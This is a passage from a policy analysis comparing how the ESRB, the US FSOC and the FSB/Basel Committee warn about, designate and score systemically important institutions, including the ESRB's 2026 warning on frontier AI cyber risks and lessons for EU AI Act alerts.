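The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks build up in good times to absorb losses in bad ones. Denmark and Sweden both earned full marks for raising their buffers, Denmark in steps to 2.5% and Sweden to 2%. But Denmark was following a strategy of its own Systemic Risk Council, and Sweden's increase was already its supervisor's policy, so both countries might well have done the same if the ESRB had never written to them. Belgium's circular, issued a month after the ESRB's recommendation became public, is better evidence of influence. So is Austria's change of course, although Austrian officials may also have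 had domestic reasons.

The effect on risk is even harder to see. The ESRB found that vulnerabilities remained elevated in all six countries despite their good grades, and that house prices in most of them kept rising until 2022. When prices turned, the assessors attributed this largely to higher interest rates. The Unassuming Economist (2022), a blog that reposted the ESRB's findings, reported that housing risks were still high in five of the eleven countries the board had written to in 2019. For some structural reforms, such as changes to tax rules that encourage borrowing, the assessors checked only whether a measure went in the right direction, not whether it was big enough.

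Recommendations probably help officials who already lean towards acting, by giving them a deadline and an outside authority to cite. There is little sign that they change a government's decision once it is made. This may be partly because the board's members are barred from holding any function in a national government, so the ministers who would have to change mortgage law have no vote on what the ESRB asks of them.

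### Stronger powers in London, an extra rung in Copenhagen

The power to make authorities act or explain is roughly in the middle of the range countries have tried. Of 58 countries with comparable data for 2018, 47 had a financial-stability committee. Of those committees, 34 had only soft powers, such as sharing information and coordinating their members, 10 could require others to comply or explain, and 3 could impose changes directly.

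Britain's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) has powers of both kinds. Parliament must approve the tools for its binding directions in advance, so the argument about whether a measure is legitimate takes place before the emergency. That works for mortgage limits, which people understand well, but it would be harder for a danger that nobody had described when legislators drew up the list of tools.

The FPC doesn't always need to issue a direction, as its 2014 recommendation on large mortgages showed. Senior officials of the PRA and the FCA, the two regulators it addresses, vote on the committee, so they are much more closely involved in its recommendations than a Danish minister is in one from the ESRB.

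Denmark's Systemic Risk Council can make an observation when a risk starts to build, issue a warning if the risk becomes more serious, and finally issue a recommendation, which the recipient must follow or explain why it hasn't. Observations are useful because they let the council put a mild concern on record instead of having to choose between a full alarm and silence. If it later issues a warning, the government can hardly claim to be surprised. Danish governments still don't always act on the council's advice. They followed its strategy on capital buffers but left borrowing limits alone during the same period.

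### The ESRB's warning about frontier AI

In June 2026 the ESRB issued a warning about AI, the weaker of its two instruments. *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) covers models that can find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them. According to the ESRB's press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the board had rated systemic cyber risk as "elevated" in March and raised the rating to "severe" in June.

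A jump in what the models could do changed the ESRB's mind. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the analysis behind the warning, relies on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, or about 11 steps. The newest models in spring 2026 could complete all 32 on the same budget.

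The ESRB then considered how this ability could affect the stability of banks. Security in finance depends on having time to repair flaws before attackers exploit them. A researcher who discovers a flaw usually gives the software company 90 days to repair it before making it public, and attackers used to need days or weeks to turn a known flaw into a working attack. AI models can do this in minutes or hours. They can even use a new patch to identify the faulty code, then attack everyone who has not installed the patch yet.

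Banks therefore have to install patches faster, which is itself risky. They normally test a patch first, because a bad one can bring down the systems it was meant to protect. If dozens of critical patches arrive at once, a bank must either skip some of the testing or leave known flaws unpatched. Many banks also use the same software and cloud providers, so one flaw could hit a large number of them on the same day, which makes the risk systemic in the financial sense rather than confined to individual banks.

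The evidence that the models are capable is strong, but the evidence of harm is thin. The British test used a simulated company rather than a real bank with a security team watching. The ESRB acknowledged that there was little data on how the models perform in the real world, and much of its account rests on what they "are reported" to do. It described three hypothetical scenarios, from attacks on small banks and crypto firms to disruption of the whole system, but did not estimate their probabilities. It also expects defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, so its warning concerns the years before then. A board that waited for data on actual losses could not act until those losses had occurred, so acting on test results seems reasonable here, provided readers understand that "severe" was a judgement rather than a measurement.

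### A warning without a reply date

The board adopted the warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July, 12 days later. The housing warnings took longer, 67 to 88 days, mainly because the ESRB first collected replies from individual governments. Its only other general warning, issued in September 2022 about the state of the financial system, took a week.

The ESRB addressed the warning to all EU institutions and member states. It did not address Anthropic or OpenAI, whose models it used as examples, even though it wrote that an effective response would need AI providers, software companies and security firms as well as banks and authorities. Its requests to authorities are broad. It asks them to make sure that payment and settlement systems are adequately protected, take the new risks into account in their supervision, and see that bank boards are committed to dealing with those risks. It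 also says the EU should secure access to new models, because the leading developers are almost all American or Chinese and European banks could be left with weaker tools than their attackers.

None of the addressees has to answer. The warning sets no deadline for a reply, and the regulation requires a timeline only for recommendations. The ESRB promised to reassess the risk every quarter and to consider further action if necessary. It could turn the warning into a recommendation, as it did with eight of the housing warnings, but those changes took between two and a half and five years.

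The ECB's banking supervisors did set a deadline, in a letter published the same day as the warning. It told the largest euro-area banks to produce an action plan against AI-enabled attacks by 31 October 2026. The warning cannot have prompted the letter, because the text the board adopted in June already cited the supervisors' request. More probably, the two bodies reached the same conclusion together, since their people talk all the time and the ECB's president chairs the ESRB. The ECB could insist on a date because it supervises the banks, but nobody in the financial system has that kind of authority over AI developers.

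The European Commission, as an EU institution, was among the recipients of the European Systemic Risk Board's (ESRB) formal warning about the most advanced AI models. The ESRB noted that interpreting and enforcing the AI Act could address some of its concerns. The Commission had received the warning by July 2026, weeks before it gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on those models, but it had no duty to say how it would respond.

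PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank of England, where the FPC sits, also published a report on 7 July about the danger that frontier models pose to the cyber defences of financial firms. The FPC could go further than the ESRB did on a concern like this by issuing a recommendation that the PRA and FCA would have to follow or explain why they had not. However, neither regulator supervises AI developers, so even a binding direction from the FPC could only strengthen banks' defences against the models.

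### What a duty to answer would add to an AI alert

A duty modelled on the ESRB's would be easy to write into the alert procedure. When the AI Office decided how to respond to an alert, it would have to tell the scientific panel which measures it was launching or why it was launching none. The duty could apply even when the subject was too sensitive to publish. Under the ESRB's rules, replies to a confidential recommendation still go to the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. An alert that described how to get a model to design a weapon would need similar treatment.

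The main benefit of requiring an answer would be learning why the AI Office had refused to act. If it closes the alert in silence, outsiders can't tell what the reason was. The office might find the panel's evidence weak. It might agree about the danger but doubt that the Act covers a model still in testing, or it might simply have nobody free to investigate. The panel could respond to the first reason by gathering better evidence, but only legislators can deal with the second, and whoever sets the budget would have to deal with the third.

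Written reasons are valuable in large part because they can be shown to be wrong. The ESRB's assessors could show that Danish house prices had fallen too late to justify Denmark's inaction only because the Danish authorities had given falling prices as their written reason.

An alert is closer to an ESRB warning than to an ESRB recommendation, because it states a suspicion and need not propose a remedy. The AI Office would have to answer the suspicion by saying whether it shares the panel's view of the model and what it intends to do next. The housing warnings suggest that this is workable. In 2016, Austria's ministry had no remedy to accept or refuse, but it still stated clearly that it disagreed and on what point.

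The ESRB's timetable, however, would be too slow for AI. Germany had a year and a half to report on the recommendation it received, and the ESRB took another year to grade its response. In the British test that alarmed the ESRB, models went in about half a year from completing a third of an attack to completing all of it. The AI Office has two weeks to decide and will need a reason by then, so it could reasonably give that reason with its decision.

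The AI Office could reply promptly and honestly and still not act. When the Danish authorities replied late, gave reasons that the assessors rebutted, and left their borrowing limits unchanged, the only consequence was an orange cell in a table.

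## Designating firms by judgement and defending the decision in court

A designation by the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) takes effect without another authority's agreement. The designated company can sue, however, and the only one to sue won.

### Two grounds and ten factors

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets FSOC designate a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer or a finance company, on either of two grounds. The first is that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. The second is that the company's activities could do so because of their size, concentration or links with other firms, even if the company is financially sound.

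FSOC must consider ten factors that Congress listed, including how much a company has borrowed, how closely it deals with other large financial firms, how much credit it provides to households and businesses, how far it relies on short-term funding and how strictly other regulators already supervise it. Congress did not assign weights to these factors or set a passing score, so two members can agree on every figure about an insurer and still disagree about whether to designate it.

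### From the first letter to the final vote

FSOC reviews a company in two stages, and the guidance it proposed in the Federal Register (2026) would largely keep both. In the first stage, staff study public information and information from other regulators. FSOC tells the company about the review at least 60 days before voting on whether to move to the second stage, and the company may submit its own material. In the second stage, the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury office that gathers data for FSOC, asks the company for internal information such as its funding terms and exposures to other firms.

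Members then vote twice. A proposed designation needs seven votes if all ten seats are filled, including that of the Treasury Secretary, who therefore has a veto. FSOC must then explain its reasons to the company, which can ask for a closed hearing. A second vote with the same majority makes the designation final. FSOC does not name the company before then, presumably because a rumour of official concern could scare off its lenders.

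FSOC must review each designation at least once a year and lift it if the company no longer meets either ground. In an emergency, section 113(f) allows members to waive the advance notice and hearing by the same majority if they think this is necessary to prevent or reduce a threat to financial stability. They must tell the company within 24 hours, and it then has ten days to request a hearing. FSOC did not use this emergency power for any of the four companies it has designated.

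### How the four designations ended

| Company | Designated | Released | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC lifted the designation, by six votes to three |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC lifted it after the company shrank |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC lifted it |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A court rescinded it |

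GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, is the clearest success because it got off the list by becoming less dangerous, which is how designation should work. It sold most of its lending businesses, cut its assets by more than half and came to rely much less on short-term borrowing, though General Electric had other reasons to leave finance.

FSOC's releases of the two insurers are more disputed. AIG had shrunk a great deal since the government rescued it in 2008, but much of the shrinkage came before its designation, and three members voted against releasing it. Prudential had changed less. Jeremy Kress, a law professor, called its release "unwise and illegal" in the subtitle of *The Last SIFI* (2018), where SIFI stands for systemically important financial institution. Prudential was the last company on the list, and FSOC has not added one since.

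### MetLife goes to court

In July 2013 FSOC told MetLife, then the largest life insurer in the United States, that it had reached the last stage of a review. The rules at the time did not require FSOC to tell the company about the earlier stages. Over the next 14 months MetLife's representatives met FSOC staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. On 18 December 2014 FSOC voted 9–1 to designate the company, and it explained the decision in a document of about 300 pages.

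FSOC argued that trouble at MetLife could spread in two ways. Firms that had lent to the company or traded with it might suffer heavy losses, or MetLife might have to sell assets so fast that it drove down the value of similar assets held by others.

MetLife sued and won, even though Congress had limited the court to asking whether the designation was "arbitrary and capricious", a lenient test under which judges may not replace the agency's view with their own. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer found that FSOC had departed from its own guidance in two ways without admitting it, and had wrongly refused to consider costs.

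The first departure concerned the likelihood of distress. In its 2012 guidance, FSOC had sorted the ten factors into six categories. Three of them (size, interconnectedness and how easily others could replace the company's services) dealt with how far a company's distress would spread. FSOC had written that the other three (leverage, funding risk and existing regulation) would help it judge how vulnerable a company was to distress. With MetLife, FSOC assumed distress and considered only how far it would spread. An agency may change its policy if it explains why, but FSOC insisted that its policy had not changed.

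The second was about estimates of loss. FSOC had defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment of financial markets "sufficiently severe to inflict significant damage on the broader economy". Collyer found that FSOC had not applied this definition. It had added up other firms' exposures to MetLife without projecting what they would lose or how those losses would destabilise the market.

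A bank's exposure to a failed firm can be much larger than its loss. Suppose an insurer fails while owing a bank $2 billion, which is the amount a list of exposures would show. If the bank holds collateral worth $1.5 billion and eventually recovers half of the rest, it loses $250 million, which a big bank can absorb.

On costs, Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that the environmental regulator should have considered cost before deciding that it was "appropriate" to regulate power plants. Dodd-Frank also tells FSOC to consider any other risk-related factors it deems "appropriate", and Collyer took this to include the cost to MetLife. Nobody knew what the Federal Reserve's standards for designated insurers would cost, because they had not yet been written, but FSOC had still counted their benefits.

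The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted MetLife's motion on three counts, one of them only in part, and denied the rest. MetLife had argued that it wasn't eligible for designation at all, because a company must earn at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities, or hold at least 85% of its assets in them, and much of its business was abroad. Collyer rejected this argument.

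FSOC appealed Collyer's ruling, but after a change of administration the two sides asked the appeals court to dismiss the appeal, which it did in January 2018. So no higher court has reviewed her reasoning, and other district judges do not have to follow it. A designated company may sue either in Washington or where it has its head office, so the next case could come out differently.

### Whether these demands defeat precaution

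Critics of the ruling usually object that it makes precaution impossible. Congress wrote "could pose a threat" so that FSOC could act while a company still looked healthy. If FSOC must first show that distress is likely, it will be able to do so only when distress is close, and by then a public designation might itself cause the company to fail. AIG still had a high credit rating days before its rescue, so an estimate of its chance of failure a year or two earlier would probably have been very low.

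Weighing costs against benefits has the same problem. The expected yearly benefit of a designation is roughly

benefit = L × (p₀ − p₁)

where L is the damage to the economy if the company fails, p₀ is the yearly probability of failure without designation and p₁ the probability with it. Suppose failure would cost $500 billion and designation reduces its probability by a fifth. If p₀ is 1%, the benefit is $1 billion a year. If p₀ is 0.1%, the benefit is only $100 million. A designation that cost $300 million a year would be a bargain in the first case and a waste in the second, and nobody can reliably tell 1% from 0.1% for a company that has never failed.

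I think the objection is strong against a general rule that regulators must prove distress is likely, but Collyer set no such rule. She held FSOC to its own guidance, which FSOC could have changed by openly explaining why. Her demand for loss estimates also seems fair. If FSOC assumes that a company is failing, it should be able to estimate roughly who would lose how much. The cost ruling is harder for a regulator to avoid because it rests on the statute, so changing the guidance would not remove it.

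### Guidance that changes with the administration

FSOC has since rewritten its guidance twice and proposed a third rewrite, each time changing its position on the points that decided the MetLife case.

| Guidance | Where FSOC starts | Likelihood of distress | Costs and benefits | Damage that counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Individual companies | Three of six categories | No test | Significant |
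| 2019 | Risky activities | Assessed | Benefits must justify costs | Severe |
| 2023 | Either | Not assessed | No test | Substantial impairment of finance's support for the economy |
| 2026 proposal | Risky activities | Assessed | Benefits must justify costs | Severe |

In 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, FSOC adopted an "activities-based approach". It would look for risky products or practices across a whole market, ask the existing regulators to deal with them, and consider designating a company only if that failed. It also began to require that the damage to the economy be "severe". In 2012 the damage only had to be "significant", and "severe" had described the impairment of markets.

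Under Joe Biden, FSOC removed most of the 2019 guidance in November 2023, months after several US banks failed. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, had cited estimates that a designation under that guidance could take six years. The new guidance let FSOC choose whichever tool suited the risk, and dropped both the cost-benefit test and the assessment of likelihood. A company designated under it would have had an obvious argument in court, because FSOC would again have ignored costs.

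On 25 March 2026 FSOC voted unanimously to publish a proposal that would restore most of the 2019 guidance, according to Dallas Express' *FSOC Unanimously Approves Proposed Guidance Easing Pressure On Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) links the proposal's cost-benefit test and assessment of likelihood to both the MetLife ruling and the 2019 guidance. The firm also notes a new provision under which FSOC would treat obstacles to economic growth as a possible risk to financial stability. Burdensome regulation could then itself count as a risk.

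To make the likelihood test workable, FSOC would use measures such as distance to default, which estimates from market data how close a company is to being unable to pay its debts. It would assume a weak economy and a financial sector under stress. It would not try to show that distress was "reasonably likely", because failures are so unpredictable. But FSOC also asked the public what likelihood threshold it should apply, so it evidently had not yet decided on one.

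The costs also remain hard to estimate. The Federal Reserve tailors its standards to a company only after designation, so FSOC would not know those standards when estimating their cost. For companies that resemble banks, FSOC might use the cost of the rules for banks with at least $250 billion in assets as a stand-in, but it has no such stand-in for an insurer like MetLife.

Another new step would give a company and its regulators time to remove the threat before FSOC designated the company. After the preliminary review, FSOC would identify what they could do, and would generally expect them to do it within 180 days. If they failed and the rest of the review took as long as MetLife's, which lasted 17 months from the notice to the final vote, FSOC would designate the company about two years after first identifying the problem.

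FSOC would also be able to write to a regulator about a risk and ask for a written reply, by a set date, saying what the regulator proposed to do. This is close to the European Systemic Risk Board's act-or-explain duty, although FSOC could not require a reply.

The proposal does not appear to have been finalised by early December, which would leave the 2023 guidance in force. Comments closed on 14 May, and U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the 15 July meeting records that FSOC was still working towards a final text. Treasury's account of the next meeting, on 29 September, reprinted as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes on the budget and the minutes but none on the guidance.

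### The case for a high bar

Designation is expensive for the company and may distort competition. If FSOC designates one of two similar insurers, that insurer bears costs that its rival does not, and customers may move to the rival without making the financial system safer. By contrast, rules for an activity apply to everyone who engages in it. Existing regulators also tend to know their industries better than FSOC does.

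The Investment Adviser Association (IAA) and other trade groups want designation to be a last resort. They complain that the 2023 guidance let FSOC investigate companies that pose no threat to the wider economy, and that FSOC never made clear how it weighs the vulnerabilities it looks for. The groups represent firms that FSOC might designate, so they naturally want a high bar, but their second complaint is a good one, because a company can't reduce its risk to an acceptable level without knowing what that level is.

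### The case against it

The obvious drawback of a high bar is delay. FSOC lists this in the Federal Register as the main expected drawback of its proposal, because starting with activities and weighing costs may hold up action on a threat that designation would have dealt with better. The campaign groups Public Citizen, Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and Sierra Club oppose the proposal in their *Comment to FSOC* because it would make risky firms harder to designate. Four former heads of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, including Yellen, had objected to the similar 2019 changes for much the same reason.

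In *Regulation by Threat* (2017), Daniel Schwarcz and David Zaring argue that the possibility of designation by itself does much to reduce risk. A company that fears Federal Reserve supervision has a reason to avoid becoming too large, too indebted or too entangled with other firms, and its existing regulator has a reason to be stricter if it wants to keep FSOC from intervening. FSOC can then protect the financial system while designating very few companies, so a short list may be a sign of success.

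GE Capital's retreat from lending fits this account, although it happened after designation. So does MetLife's January 2016 announcement, made while its lawsuit was pending, that it would separate much of its US retail business, partly because of the regulatory burden. The proposed 180-day cure period would turn the threat into a formal procedure, since FSOC would tell the company how to avoid designation.

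But the threat of designation only works if companies believe it, and an empty list of designated companies doesn't show whether they are behaving well or have stopped worrying. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a council of inspectors general that oversees FSOC, found that FSOC's committee on designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company for designation and that other committees were watching for risks. The inspectors accepted this explanation and suggested changing the charter.

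Those years include the first eight months of the 2023 guidance, which made designation easier, so the change did not quickly produce any candidates. A reluctant chair can stop a designation under any guidance. The written standard probably matters most when FSOC's members want to designate a company and expect it to sue.

### Three standards of evidence

FSOC, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) and the EU's scientific panel on AI all act before harm occurs, but they must meet different legal requirements.

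| | FSOC designation | ESRB warning | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Distress or activities "could pose a threat" to US financial stability | A significant risk to EU financial stability | "Reason to suspect" a concrete Union-level risk, or that a model meets the systemic-risk conditions |
| Must the body consider costs? | Yes, according to Collyer | No | No |
| Votes needed | 7 of 10, including the chair | As few as 13 of 37 | 31 of 60 |
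| Direct effect | Federal Reserve supervision | None | The AI Office must decide whether to act |
| Direct challenge in court | Yes | Unlikely to be possible | Unlikely to be possible |

More consequential actions require more evidence, which is sensible. The ESRB's 2026 warning about frontier AI would have failed FSOC's proposed test, because the ESRB gave no probabilities for its scenarios and did not weigh the costs of a response. It did not need to do either, because the warning was not binding.

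A qualified alert is more like FSOC's vote to begin an in-depth review than its final vote. The alert and the vote to begin a review both come before the main investigation, and the Commission needs firmer evidence before it can request measures to reduce a risk. Requiring MetLife-style loss estimates from the panel would therefore apply the hardest test too early, because the experts would need the results of an investigation in order to ask for one.

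### How EU courts review precaution

A company probably cannot challenge an alert directly. EU courts hear actions against acts with binding legal effects, and an alert only obliges the AI Office to make a decision. If the Commission then designates the model, restricts it or fines its provider, the provider can challenge that decision and the evidence behind it, including the alert.

The leading case on precaution concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The EU banned this use in 1998 because resistant bacteria might spread to people. Pfizer, which made the drug, sued and lost in 2002. The judges held that the EU may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, but need not wait until the danger is fully proven. It must have a scientific risk assessment by independent experts that is as thorough as the circumstances allow. The court allowed the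 EU to go further than its own scientific committee, which saw no immediate risk, because the EU had given scientific reasons for disagreeing.

EU judges, like American ones, leave technical judgements largely to the authorities and look for clear errors, which they sometimes find. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled most of the restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide suspected of harming bees, because the Commission had not assessed their consequences. The court upheld restrictions on three other insecticides the same day. The fipronil ruling closely resembles Collyer's on costs, although the judges applied different laws.

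A court can also annul a Commission decision because of a mistake by the experts. The Commission had classified certain powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled, relying on an opinion from the EU chemicals agency's risk committee. The General Court annulled the classification in 2022 because the committee had accepted a key study in rats without properly considering how the particles clump together, which affects how badly they overload the lungs. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025.

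### What an alert file would need

These cases are about chemicals and medicines, and nobody knows how closely EU judges would follow them in a case about an AI model. They still give a fair idea of which regulators' files hold up in court.

Suppose panel members test a model on a simulated hospital network and it takes control in three out of ten attempts. The file should identify the exact version of the model, the tools and computing budget it had, and how the testers defined success. It should also report the seven failures. After the titanium dioxide case, a company's lawyers will look first for a flaw in the method, and any omission by the panel will make one easier to find.

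In the file, the panel also has to connect the test to a risk in the EU. A real hospital has staff who may notice an intruder, and attackers may already have other tools that work just as well. The panel doesn't have to settle these points to have a "reason to suspect", but it should say how much they weaken its conclusion and record any serious disagreement among its members. An alert that only describes what an imaginary future version of the model might do would be close to the hypothetical risk that the judges ruled out in Pfizer's case.

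If the panel publishes criteria for its alerts, it should follow them or explain openly why it has not. FSOC lost in court largely because it did neither. If the panel published no criteria to avoid the same result, providers would not know what it considers dangerous, and the panel would find it harder to show that it treats companies alike.

The AI Office is responsible for the rest of the work. Before restricting a model, the Commission would have to show that a milder measure would not be enough and, except perhaps in an emergency, hear the provider. After the fipronil ruling, the Commission would also be wise to assess how the restriction would harm the people and businesses that use the model. Some of the evidence may be too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, but courts can handle such evidence. Collyer, for example, first issued her opinion under seal and let both sides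 propose redactions.

Suing does not suspend an EU measure, though a company can ask the court to suspend it while the case is pending. The fipronil judgment came almost five years after the Commission imposed the restrictions. A provider that won its case after that long would probably have retired the model years earlier.

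## Designating firms and models by a score

The MetLife case was decided on how FSOC had used its judgement. A regulator can avoid part of that argument by choosing its measures and thresholds in advance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) does this for the world's largest banks, as does the EU's AI Act, much more crudely, for AI models.

### How the bank score works

The FSB named its first group of banks in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, developed the method and calculates the scores every year. The FSB and national authorities make the final decision.

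According to the Basel Committee's rulebook chapter *Global systemically important banks*, the score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do and ignores how likely the failure is. The Committee is open about leaving out likelihood, unlike FSOC in the MetLife case. Without it, a reckless bank scores no higher than a careful one with the same balance sheet. Credit Suisse was on the list when it collapsed in 2023, but only because of the damage its collapse would do.

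The score has five categories, each worth 20%: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, substitutability (how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's services) and complexity. They contain 13 indicators, and the calculation is the same for each:

indicator score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample)

The sample consists of the 75 largest banks in the world, any others on the previous year's list and a few that national supervisors add. A bank with 3% of the sample's total for an indicator scores 300 basis points on that indicator. The Committee averages the indicators within each category, using uneven weights in the substitutability category, and then averages the five category scores. A bank that scores at least 130 basis points overall goes on the list.

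### One bank from raw figures to surcharge

The bank below is invented, but the sample totals are the real end-2024 figures from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page.

| Category | Indicator | Bank (€bn) | Sample (€bn) | Indicator score | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 2,246 | 112,282 | 200 | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims | 796 | 26,525 | 300 | 290 |
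| | Liabilities | 610 | 21,778 | 280 | |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 249 | 11,305 | 220 | 220 |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 267 | 11,117 | 240 | |
| | Securities outstanding | 404 | 20,204 | 200 | |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients | 3,418 | 227,864 | 150 | 167 |
| | Payments | 68,978 | 3,448,906 | 200 | |
| | Underwriting | 182 | 9,105 | 200 | |
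| | Trading volume, fixed income | 2,427 | 242,670 | 100 | |
| | Trading volume, shares and other | 2,509 | 250,876 | 100 | |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives | 25,056 | 715,872 | 350 | 317 |
| | Assets without observable prices | 22.7 | 756 | 300 | |
| | Securities for trading or sale | 133.4 | 4,445 | 300 | |

In the substitutability category, custody and payments count for a third each, and underwriting and trading volume for a sixth each. The overall score is

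(200 + 290 + 220 + 167 + 317) ÷ 5 = 238.8

which rounds to 239. Scores from 230 to 329 belong to the second of five buckets, so the bank needs extra capital worth 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more). If those assets come to €800 billion, the surcharge is €12 billion.

In 2013 the Committee found that the substitutability category was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody by more than it had intended, so it capped the category at 500. A custody bank that would otherwise score 900 in the category loses 80 points from its overall score, most of the width of a bucket. The cap may be sensible, but it shows that the scores depend a good deal on judgements the Committee made when it designed the formula.

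### The 2026 list

The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026, with the same 29 banks as the year before. The bucket sizes and the two moves come from *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经).

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
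| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 banks, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Standard Chartered and Wells Fargo |

BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down one. The FSB attributed the changes to the banks' business and said that complexity had the largest effect on scores.

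BNP Paribas (2026) explained that its new bucket is based on figures for 31 December 2025, but that the resulting 2% surcharge does not start until 1 January 2028. The move may also raise the bank's capital requirement less than it appears to. French supervisors separately require a buffer for the bank's domestic importance. That buffer will also reach 2% in January 2028, and only the higher of the two applies. The bank's minimum leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures regardless of risk, would still rise from 3.85% to 4.10% if nothing else changes.

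Supervisors can override the formula, but the Basel rules expect this to be rare. To change where the formula places a bank, a supervisor must provide documented, verifiable evidence about the impact of the bank's failure. It may not argue that the bank is unusually safe or that its country would handle a failure well. A home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its own bank's requirement than to raise it, while the reverse is true for foreign supervisors. This seems a good defence against governments that want to favour their own banks or burden their rivals'.

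The score also measures each bank relative to the others in the sample. The sample's total exposures grew by 69% between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, while the cut-off stayed at 130. A bank that grew at the same pace as the others kept the same size score. The list can therefore show which banks matter most, but not whether large banks as a group have become more dangerous.

### Shrinking for the new year

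Most of the indicators are balances on a single day, usually 31 December, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking for a few days. Suppose the invented bank cuts all its year-end balances by 5%. Its payments and trading volumes, which are measured over the whole year, stay the same, but its score still falls from 239 to 228. That puts it in the lowest bucket and reduces its capital requirement by €4 billion, although it may be back to its normal size by mid-January.

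When it proposed a reform, the Basel Committee pointed out that window dressing by some banks raises the scores of those that don't do it, because it reduces the sample totals. If every other bank in the sample cut its balances by 5% and the invented bank kept its own unchanged, the invented bank's score would rise from 239 to about 250.

Markus Behn and co-authors (2019) and Luis Garcia, Ulf Lewrick and Taja Sečnik (2021) found that, at the end of the year, European banks reduced the activities that count towards the score. Garcia and co-authors concluded that the reductions could be large enough to lower a bank's surcharge or keep the bank off the list.

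A year-end dip can have causes other than the score, since clients trade less in late December and some countries tax banks on their year-end balance sheets. Basel Committee research published in 2024 tried to separate the score's effect from these other causes. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Committee saw sizeable adjustments, particularly in derivatives, and attributed around half of the year-end contractions to window dressing. If a bank's derivatives fell by 8% in December, on that estimate about four percentage points of the fall would be an attempt to lower its score.

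The IIF (2024), a trade association for banks and other financial firms, replied that the proposal did not rest on robust evidence of such behaviour. Its members would pay for the reform, but its objection is reasonable when applied to the size of the effect, since nobody can observe a bank's motives directly. It is less convincing as an argument for keeping year-end figures. Even if banks were shrinking at year-end for innocent reasons, a figure from that day would still be a poor measure of their importance during the rest of the year.

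The Basel Committee (2024) proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the reporting year. If the invented bank shrank by 5% for only the last week of December, its average balances would fall by about 0.1% and its score would still round to 239. It would have to stay smaller for most of the year to reach the lower bucket, as the surcharge is meant to encourage. The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window dressing on 16 October and opened a consultation on the whole scoring method the same day.

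### Why the FSB gave up its list of insurers

The FSB also used to publish a list of systemically important insurers. The first list, in July 2013, had nine insurers, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial, the three that FSOC designated. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) had designed a score with five categories, as for banks, but weighted them very differently. Size counted for only 5% and interconnectedness for 40%. Business outside traditional insurance counted for 45%, because AIG had nearly failed through financial bets rather than by insuring homes and cars.

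The last list of insurers appeared in 2016. By then supervisors were starting to doubt that a list suited the industry. Depositors can withdraw their money from a bank in days, but most policyholders can claim only after an accident, a fire or a death, so a traditional insurer tends to fail slowly. Insurers may do more harm together than alone. If dozens of them hold similar bonds and sell at the same time, they can drive down prices even though none is big enough to make a list. A list also subjects an insurer just above the cutoff to strict rules that don't apply to one just below it.

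In 2019 the IAIS adopted the Holistic Framework, under which supervisors monitor risky activities across the whole sector and apply measures in proportion to the risk. The FSB suspended its own list of insurers from the start of 2020 while it watched how the framework worked, and permanently discontinued the list in December 2022. It has kept a narrower list of insurers that must plan for their own orderly failure. The FSB's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) reports that the FSB affirmed its use of the Holistic Framework when it updated this narrower list.

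The insurers' objection also applies to AI. If the danger comes from a technique that many small developers can copy, a list of the largest models will miss most of it.

### The AI Act's single number

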